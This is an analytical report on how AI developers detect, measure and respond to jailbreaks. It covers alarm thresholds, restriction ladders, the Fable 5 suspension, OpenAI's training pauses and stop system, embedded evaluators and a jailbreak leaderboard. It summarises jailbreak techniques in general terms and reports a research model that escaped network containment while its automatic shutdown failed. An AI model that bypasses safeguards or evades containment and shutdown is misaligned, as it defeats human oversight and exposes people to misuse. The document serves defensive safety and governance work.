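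Outsiders also increasingly measure both protection and helpfulness. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, and how well they answer harmless ones. But greater helpfulness can offset weaker protection in any combined score, so a developer checking a control target should keep the two results separate.

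### Response measures

Four measures show how well a developer handles jailbreaks over time. The last column gives invented results for a single case.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the earliest known use of the jailbreak to the first report or alarm | 3.5 days |
| Time to patch | From that report or alarm to the repair being live on every affected product, with time to containment listed separately | 2 days, contained after 4 hours |
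| Share of variants blocked | New variants, written by people outside the patch team, that the released system blocks | 147 of 150 |
| False positives added | The rise in the share of harmless requests blocked, on one sample run through both versions | 0.02 percentage points |

Time to patch should start when the report arrives. If it starts when staff confirm the jailbreak, an email that nobody reads never counts as a delay.

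Average repair times can also hide slow repairs. If a developer repairs nine jailbreaks in one day each and a tenth in 30 days, the median is one day and the mean is 3.9. The failure budget depends on the total of 39 days, more than three-quarters of which comes from the tenth case. Leaving out unresolved cases would be even worse, because the developer could improve its record by never closing the hardest ones. It should report unresolved cases separately, with their age and severity.

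Few outsiders can see any of this today. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix them for each model. That would put useful pressure on slow companies. But if speed were the only published measure of a repair, companies could improve it most easily by blocking only the exact prompt in the report. The clearinghouse should therefore also publish the share of variants each repair blocks and the false positives it adds.

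## Deciding when to restrict, withdraw and restore a model

A repair can take weeks, and a temporary block may stop only some attacks. The developer has to decide who can keep using the model, and for what, until the repair is ready.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a general procedure for these decisions, modelled on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. The developer prepares by choosing the conditions that will trigger a restriction, deciding who has the authority to act, and arranging fallbacks for customers. It then monitors the model and restricts it when one of those conditions is met. Afterwards it repairs the model, restores access and reviews what went wrong. The procedure works only while the developer controls access, so it doesn't apply to models whose weights have been published.

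### The ladder of responses

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 possible restrictions, from banning individual users to destroying the model. Four steps cover most failures of safeguards against misuse.

| Step | What the developer does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier | Lowers the threshold for blocking a request | The jailbreak makes harmful requests look harmless to the classifier |
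| Routing to a weaker model | Sends requests on the affected subject to a model that can do less harm | The classifier can't recognise the subject, or the weaker model is also dangerous |
| Verified users only | Keeps the model open to vetted customers and closes it to everyone else | Attackers take over vetted accounts |
| Suspension | Withdraws the model from everyone | Attackers already have a copy of the weights |

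Routing can reduce risk a great deal with fairly little disruption to users. Suppose hacking accounts for half of the illustrative model's 20 units of pre-mitigation risk, and a universal jailbreak removes all protection against it. Residual risk rises to 10.2 units a year, which would use up the 0.6 units the developer has to spare in about 22 days. The developer then routes hacking requests to an older model that could do only a tenth as much harm, and the classifier recognises 90% of them. Residual risk falls to about 2.1 units a year, and the 0.6 units last for more than four months, which is long enough for almost any repair. People who use the model for other work will barely notice. But if the jailbreak also hides the subject of a request from the classifier, routing does not help, and the developer has to close the model to unverified users.

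Restricting a model to vetted customers may not be enough. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company decides against keeping its model available to vetted customers during an attack, because attackers could use another company's leaked model to hack into those customers' accounts.

The developer can combine these steps with others, such as a cap on requests per hour, which slows attacks that need many requests. It can also return to an earlier version of the model, provided the same jailbreak doesn't work on that version. If nobody knows whether it does, the developer may have to withdraw the earlier version as well.

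### Triggers set in advance

After a failure, incomplete evidence and the prospect of a quick repair give the people in charge reasons to wait. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to set thresholds for action beforehand. In their example for biological weapons, the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Once it is met, the developer calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous-generation model.

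That threshold comes late, since the user already has the design. The illustrative developer can choose triggers that fire earlier.

| Trigger (illustrative) | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Measured leakage reaches the alarm level | Start a repair and make the classifier stricter | Route the affected subject if the repair isn't live within a month |
| Staff confirm a jailbreak in the top two severity levels | Route the affected subject within 4 hours | Limit access to verified users if the jailbreak still works a day later |
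| A leakage test is a week overdue | Stop adding users and products | Treat the test as failed once it is a month overdue |
| Classifiers or logs stop working | Send all requests to a weaker model within an hour | Suspend the affected product if they are still down after a day |

Without a trigger for overdue tests, a developer that expected a bad result could postpone the test to avoid acting on it. When monitoring fails, the developer can't tell which requests are risky, so it has to route all of them. The alarm for a monitoring failure can't depend on the logs, because they can be off too, as they were along with the classifiers during Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

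### Where to set the alarm

Suppose that leakage must stay within 5% and is rising by 0.5 percentage points a month. The developer tests monthly and needs a month to patch. In the worst case, leakage is just below the alarm level at one test. It rises by half a point before the next test reveals the problem, and by another half point while engineers work on the patch. So:

alarm level = limit − monthly rise × (months between tests + months to patch)

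This sets the alarm at 5 − 0.5 × (1 + 1), or 4%. A developer that waited until it measured 5% would exceed the limit for the whole month it spent patching. If a test were a month late, leakage could reach 5.5% even with this alarm.

The alarm threshold has to be lower still because tests are imprecise. With 300 attempts, the developer would need to set it at 7 successes, or 2.3%, to catch a true success rate of 4% at least 95% of the time. But safeguards that still let through 2% of attempts, as they did at launch, would set off that alarm in about 39% of tests. With 1,000 attempts, the threshold can be 30 successes, or 3%, and the same safeguards would set off the alarm in about 2% of tests, or roughly once in four years.

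The 5% limit may also be falling. If pre-mitigation risk doubles every eight months, it will grow from 20 to about 23.8 units during the two months the formula allows for. The limit will then be 4.2%, and the alarm has to be at 3.2% before any allowance for measurement error. Weekly tests and one-week repairs would allow a higher alarm threshold, which could be about 4.75% for a fixed 5% limit.

The formula assumes that leakage rises steadily, so it doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak that raises it from 2% to 50% overnight. Jailbreak severity therefore needs its own trigger.

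### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market three days after its release, because of a reported jailbreak.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only low-risk material.

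Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past the safeguards. In response, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, a type of order the US uses to limit foreign access to sensitive technology. It required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

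The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Outside accounts, such as Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, attribute the order to concern about the model's hacking abilities after a jailbreak enabled a use that the safeguards should have blocked. The concern was reasonable, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and someone had bypassed them within days of the launch.

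Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that holding every developer to this standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic's later tests supported its account of the Amazon report. Many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

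This answer is strong on what the researchers obtained but weaker on what the technique could do. The vulnerabilities in the report were simple, and an attacker would aim the same prompts at software that weaker models can't break. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also reports that government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Still, the government had little reason to accept the company's assessment on the first evening, before anyone independent had checked it.

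Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produced more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products on 1 July, while the company was still working to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models.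 Because the new classifier and these promises came together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to ending the suspension.

### What an agreed trigger would have changed

The suspension lasted 19 days. If the illustrative model had no working safeguards for that long, it would add about 1.04 units of expected harm, more than the tolerance for the whole year. If its safeguards still leaked only 2%, suspending it for the same period would prevent about 0.02 units. The value of a suspension therefore depends almost entirely on how serious the jailbreak is, which testers can often find out in a day or two.

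An agreed trigger could have required an independent tester to assess the Amazon technique within, say, 48 hours, with a restriction in the meantime. Anthropic could have routed requests about software vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8 and left the rest of Fable 5 running. On the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating, so the result would probably have been a routine patch.

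But the government might have insisted on a stricter agreement, such as one that required suspension whenever a jailbreak produced working exploit code. The Amazon report could have met that condition, and Fable 5 would then have gone offline anyway. Even so, Anthropic and its customers would have known why, and what had to happen before the model could return. As it was, nobody outside the government could have said on 13 June whether blocking 99% of attempts would be enough to bring it back.

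Planning would also have shown which restrictions were technically possible. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. For safeguards against misuse, a list of verified customers is probably more useful than a nationality check, but a developer has to build that list before an emergency.

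No private agreement would have prevented the government from using its national security powers. After the Fable 5 order, the government moved towards restricting access before launch. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Still, starting with few users makes a failure easier to handle, because fewer customers lose a service they rely on.

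### OpenAI's pauses and its stop system

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in the following months. The pauses affected training and testing, not a public product, and the main worry was what the models might do on their own. They are still useful examples of how triggers work in practice.

OpenAI had set one of the triggers in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, to work out further protections. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. The illustrative developer also acts before it has proof, setting its alarm at 3% so that it begins a repair when the test can no longer rule out 4% leakage.

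OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI paused this training for the latest models intended for release, after the warning about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had also stopped research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could safely resume.

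OpenAI also introduced a rule for its most serious monitoring alerts. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September, a research model used a gap in the network's filtering to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for models from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training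 now runs offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI has also described a central stop system for its research computers. *Control Room* says that the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the next time the job asks for model output, the computers check whether it still has permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the computers temporarily store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again.

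Public products use different infrastructure, and OpenAI says it has separate arrangements for taking models offline there. A public product could also refuse requests if its classifiers stopped responding. That would protect against silent failures, but a brief fault would interrupt service for every customer, so routing requests to a weaker model is usually the better default.

For most misuse, 35 seconds is faster than necessary. The illustrative model adds about 0.055 units of harm on an average day without safeguards, so an hour's delay in stopping it matters little unless attackers are rushing to use a new jailbreak. Noticing a failure and deciding how to respond usually take much longer. But the September failure is a good reason to practise the shutdown, since staff might otherwise not discover that it doesn't work until they need it.

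### Revenue, customers and false alarms

When OpenAI paused training, it delayed its own research. Withdrawing a public model also affects customers, reduces the developer's revenue and may damage its reputation. Suppose a unit of harm is valued at $1 million and the illustrative product earns $5 million a day. A day of complete safeguard failure then adds about $55,000 of expected harm. A manager who compared these two figures on the day of a failure would never suspend the model, even after it had used up its tolerance for the year.

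The developer sets a tolerance in advance partly to avoid weighing lost revenue against harm, since the developer keeps the revenue while other people suffer the harm. But that comparison is still a good argument against suspending a whole product when a narrower measure would be enough. If routing affects 2% of requests, the developer may lose little revenue and still remove most of the added risk.

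Competition makes these decisions harder. Customers may move to a rival with weaker safeguards, and attackers can do the same. If Anthropic's tests were right, anything attackers lost when Fable 5 was suspended was available from GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share the losses from a withdrawal through a mutual insurance fund, like those used by shipowners. The fund would need rules to stop companies from joining only to collect payouts. Companies can also share information about a dangerous failure so that rivals can check their own models.

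A withdrawal is hardest on customers who have built the model into their own services. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. In a hospital or power company, a sudden interruption could cause serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want safety-critical customers to have fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should require these fallbacks and allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency without breaching its uptime guarantees. The developer should contact safety-critical customers first.

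A fallback plan may not work in practice, so the customer has to test it regularly, and the developer has to check that the older model can withstand the jailbreak that caused the withdrawal. Some uses may have no adequate fallback, and for those the customer should depend less on the model from the start.

False alarms would soon discredit any system that suspended the model automatically after one bad test. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for severe responses. In the illustrative example, the developer could respond to a first alarm at 3% by making the classifier stricter while repeating the test with 1,000 new attempts. If safeguards at 2% have a 2% chance of setting off each alarm, they will set off two in a row only 0.04% of the time, or about once in 200 years of monthly tests. A real rise to 4% would set off both alarms more than 90%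 of the time.

If someone has posted a universal jailbreak or the classifiers have stopped working, the developer shouldn't wait for a second test, because the exposure is too great and staff can confirm these failures in minutes. But staff should reproduce a reported jailbreak before imposing severe restrictions. Otherwise, anyone could take the model offline with a fabricated report.

### Who may decide

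Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits a planned release but may be too slow for an emergency at night. It also leaves the final decision with the people responsible for revenue.

In one scenario described by O'Brien and colleagues, an emergency occurs at 5 am, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team consults the response plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The plan has to grant that authority explicitly, and the company has to protect staff who use it in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, staff will probably spend the time trying to wake somebody more senior.

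Other industries give many people the authority to stop production, withdraw a product or pause a trial. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon's customer service staff can remove a product from sale after complaints about defects. Restarting can require more people to agree. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, but regulators reviewed the decision to resume.

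The illustrative developer could copy that imbalance. Any senior member of the safety or security team could impose a restriction for 48 hours, after which it would lapse unless a committee extended it, limiting the harm from a mistaken restriction. But if a trigger in the written plan had fired, the leadership could not let the restriction expire until the developer met the conditions for restoring access. An outside body could also hold some of this authority, which would help when everyone inside the company has a financial interest in keeping the model online.

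### Conditions for restoring access

O'Brien and colleagues call for an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. After less extreme failures, they want extensive testing first, ideally involving outsiders. OpenAI's September pause had similar conditions. TechSpot reports that the company planned to validate its fixes and finish additional adversarial testing before resuming. It would start a new training run with improved alignment rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

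OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Similarly, the developer of a withdrawn model should have to show that it is safe enough to return, rather than restoring it because nobody has found another problem.

The illustrative developer could restore full access once it has met these conditions:

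- Staff know what caused the failure and have checked other products and models for the same cause.
- The repaired system allows at most 12 successes in 1,000 new attack attempts.
- People who did not work on the repair, including whoever reported the jailbreak, have tried to get past it.
- Test requests show that blocking, logging and alarms work in every product, and staff have practised shutting the model down again.
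- Staff have searched stored conversations for earlier uses of the jailbreak and banned the people who misused it.
- Someone who is not responsible for the product's revenue has approved the return in writing.

The limit of 12 successes is much stricter than the 5% ceiling, because meeting it supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that leakage is no more than 2%. If the developer restored the model at 3.9%, the model would probably set off the alarm at the next test, and the developer might have to restrict it again. But safeguards with a true leakage of 2% would almost always fail the stricter test. If the repair brings leakage down to 1%, the system will pass about 79% of the time.

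Even after a good result, access should return gradually, beginning with verified users. A gradual return helps reveal configuration errors and excessive blocking, which affect many ordinary requests, but it reveals much less about leakage. Suppose the full product receives 20 serious misuse attempts a week, and the developer first reopens it to a tenth of users. The developer can expect about two attempts in the first week. If the repaired safeguards miss one attempt in ten, the developer has only about a 19% chance of seeing a failure that week, even if it detects every failure.

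Some repairs will not meet these conditions, and the developer can then limit the model to verified users, permanently route requests on the dangerous subject elsewhere, or retire the model. When a repair succeeds, the developer should set a date for reviewing any remaining emergency restrictions. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that blocked ordinary coding requests more often, and Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier. Without a review date, a restriction meant to last two weeks can easily stay for a year, because removing it always carries some risk and the people it inconveniences rarely take part in the decision.

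## Independent checks and what current rules require

The illustrative developer chooses its own control target, runs the test and grades the answers. If the result is bad, it also has to pay for repairs or give up revenue. This can make the result look better than it should, even if nobody cheats. The test allows up to 8 successes in 300 attempts. Suppose 10 attempts succeed, but two of the answers are so vague that staff could argue they wouldn't help anyone. Discarding those two turns a failed test into a pass, and people who want the model to stay online will find the argument easier to accept.

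Graders disagree about how to label attempted jailbreaks even when they have nothing to gain. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, pairs of FAR.AI's red-teamers independently labelled the same 120 attempts. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but low enough that a grader with something to gain could skew the results.

Developers also have to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR examined a private version of the report, along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is a single disagreement about a different risk, and it doesn't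 prove that Anthropic was biased. But anyone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for raising it.

### What an outside tester needs

Independent testers have to test the version that customers use, with the same settings. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, turning on step-by-step reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. Someone who tested only with reasoning on would learn little about how well the model resists these attacks for customers who leave it off.

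Access before launch doesn't solve this problem for long. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). A launch candidate may closely match the product on its first day, but not after six months of patches. The tester can check whether the special version still matches the product by repeating some of the attacks through ordinary paid accounts. If the special version blocks 98% of them and the product blocks 90%, a certificate based on the special version would overstate the product's protection.

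Testers also need access to logs and settings. By attacking a safeguard from outside, they can learn that it is weak today, but not when it weakened or how long the developer took to notice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, for example on whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. Tests of Anthropic's public products could not have revealed the eleven-month fault on its contractors' platforms, but an evaluator with access to the settings might have found it.

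Finally, the tester needs to be free to publish a bad result. A developer has good reason to keep the wording of a working jailbreak secret, but much less reason to hide the version tested, the date, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. Publishing a failure could still attract attackers before the repair is ready, so a short delay is reasonable. The contract should set an end date for the delay so that the developer can't postpone publication indefinitely.

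### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI avoided most of these negotiations by testing models through the interfaces that any developer can pay to use. It launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 to compare companies' safeguards under the same conditions.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a technical manual. The others strengthen or disguise that request, or follow up on the model's first answer. The researchers combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

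FAR.AI tried the attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the goals are technical requests that are dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so each attack began with 8 goals per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, it moved on to 24 new goals, and if it worked on half of those, to all 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

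| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 more than three-quarters of the time, so an experienced attacker would hardly need to search for one that works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that an attacker interested only in hacking could expect to break Grok for $24. These cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

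A new version of a model can also improve on one subject and get worse on others. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A control target that averaged over all five subjects could have hidden either change.

For the two strongest models, the result shows only that they meet a minimum standard of protection. None of the 1,000 random combinations of attack techniques was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so by the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI counts more than 100 million possible combinations, so if its sample is representative, up to about 300,000 of them could work.

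The automated grader also makes the test less sensitive. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the goals to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of successful attacks, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% and wouldn't count. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because FAR.AI did find biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and the labelled sample wasn't random. Still, the grader's misses weaken the evidence from the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks but argues that this doesn't affect the ranking, which seems right because the differences are so large.

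The main limitation is that FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which are fixed in advance and not adapted to each refusal. It left out adaptive methods because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat across hundreds of attacks and goals. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes the test as deliberately not the hardest possible.

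Adaptive methods matter most against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. AISI's experts have broken both of the models that withstood FAR.AI's test. Cisco, which sells security products, found a similar gap on older models. Its single-turn attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 3% on GPT-5.4, while its attacks over several turns succeeded 11% and 25% of the time. On three Amazon models, however, the single-turn attacks succeeded more often, so a developer can't estimate an adaptive result by multiplying the static one by a fixed factor.

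The results also predate a change to the model's safeguards. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, and on 7 August Anthropic announced a biology classifier that blocks far fewer requests. That change alone would void the biology result under the rules the illustrative developer applies to its own target. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted copy of its report to help them repair their safeguards, so a better score next time may partly reflect patches against the same attacks. FAR.AI can choose new combinations of techniques, but the companies will find them easier to anticipate if they use the same 67 techniques.

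A failure is more informative than a pass, because it means that attackers can break the model with techniques that competitors already block.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

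Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

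A British parliamentary committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The same reasoning would hardly apply to a leakage figure, because a competitor could learn nothing from it about how to train a model.

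METR's work at Anthropic has so far focused more on research speed than on misuse. The remit of Accenture, a consulting firm, expressly includes testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

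An evaluator's funding affects its independence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its reports will be more convincing if it discloses its commercial ties and who has the final say over what its evaluators publish.

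OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. One critic said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

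None of the four projects is designed to measure how often customers get past the safeguards on a public product, so the illustrative developer couldn't use the results to determine whether its leakage is 2% or 6%. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls.

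The contracts are more relevant because an evaluator of misuse safeguards would need to agree on the same points. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI covers computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish its requests and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

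Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority but belongs to the organisation under review. A regulator would be a better recipient for reports of a failed control target.

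Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an engineer mentioned that a classifier was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting the failure. This protects OpenAI from gossip but could keep an important lead out of the public report. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

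Mowshowitz welcomes the projects, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but points out that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The right to describe restrictions is valuable because it lets readers tell when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see, although they still can't check the conclusion.

METR has also tried reviewing several companies through one process. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. A similar review of misuse safeguards, using the same test on the same date for every company, would make it harder for a company to choose the measure on which it does best. The review would also need to be repeatable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes'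 report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Testing by government institutes

Unlike private evaluators, AISI and CAISI don't depend on AI companies for business, and they can draw on government expertise about weapons and cyber attacks. Their record is good. AISI has found universal jailbreaks that companies' own searches missed, and CAISI checked the classifier that Anthropic built before Fable 5 returned.

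The public often can't match independent testers' results to a product. AISI's trends report doesn't name the two systems whose resistance it compares. OpenAI's system card reported AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, so the company under test wrote the account that most customers would see. Anonymity may persuade more companies to cooperate, and secrecy stops attackers from copying the test methods, but neither reason justifies withholding whether a named product met its published target.

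Companies have mostly given the institutes access voluntarily, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can offer less time or an earlier version of the model. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension that took Fable 5 offline. Companies might share weaknesses less freely with CAISI because the department can order a suspension, particularly if they don't know what result would trigger one. Agreed triggers for suspension would therefore help the testers as well as the companies.

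### What company policies require

Companies often revise their safety policies, so the date of a commitment matters. Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, the clearest interval among the three leading developers. This tells outsiders when to expect a new safety argument, but a report can reuse an old safeguard test, so it may not include a new measurement of leakage.

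OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) ties reassessment to events rather than a fixed schedule. It calls for a new assessment after a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) provides for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also allows the company to update its safeguards in response to monitoring after release.

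These triggers apply more clearly to changes the developer makes than to changes in what attackers know. Like xAI's, they depend on words such as "significant" and "materially". Neither 2025 version sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak or a maximum level of leakage.

### What the EU code and California's law require

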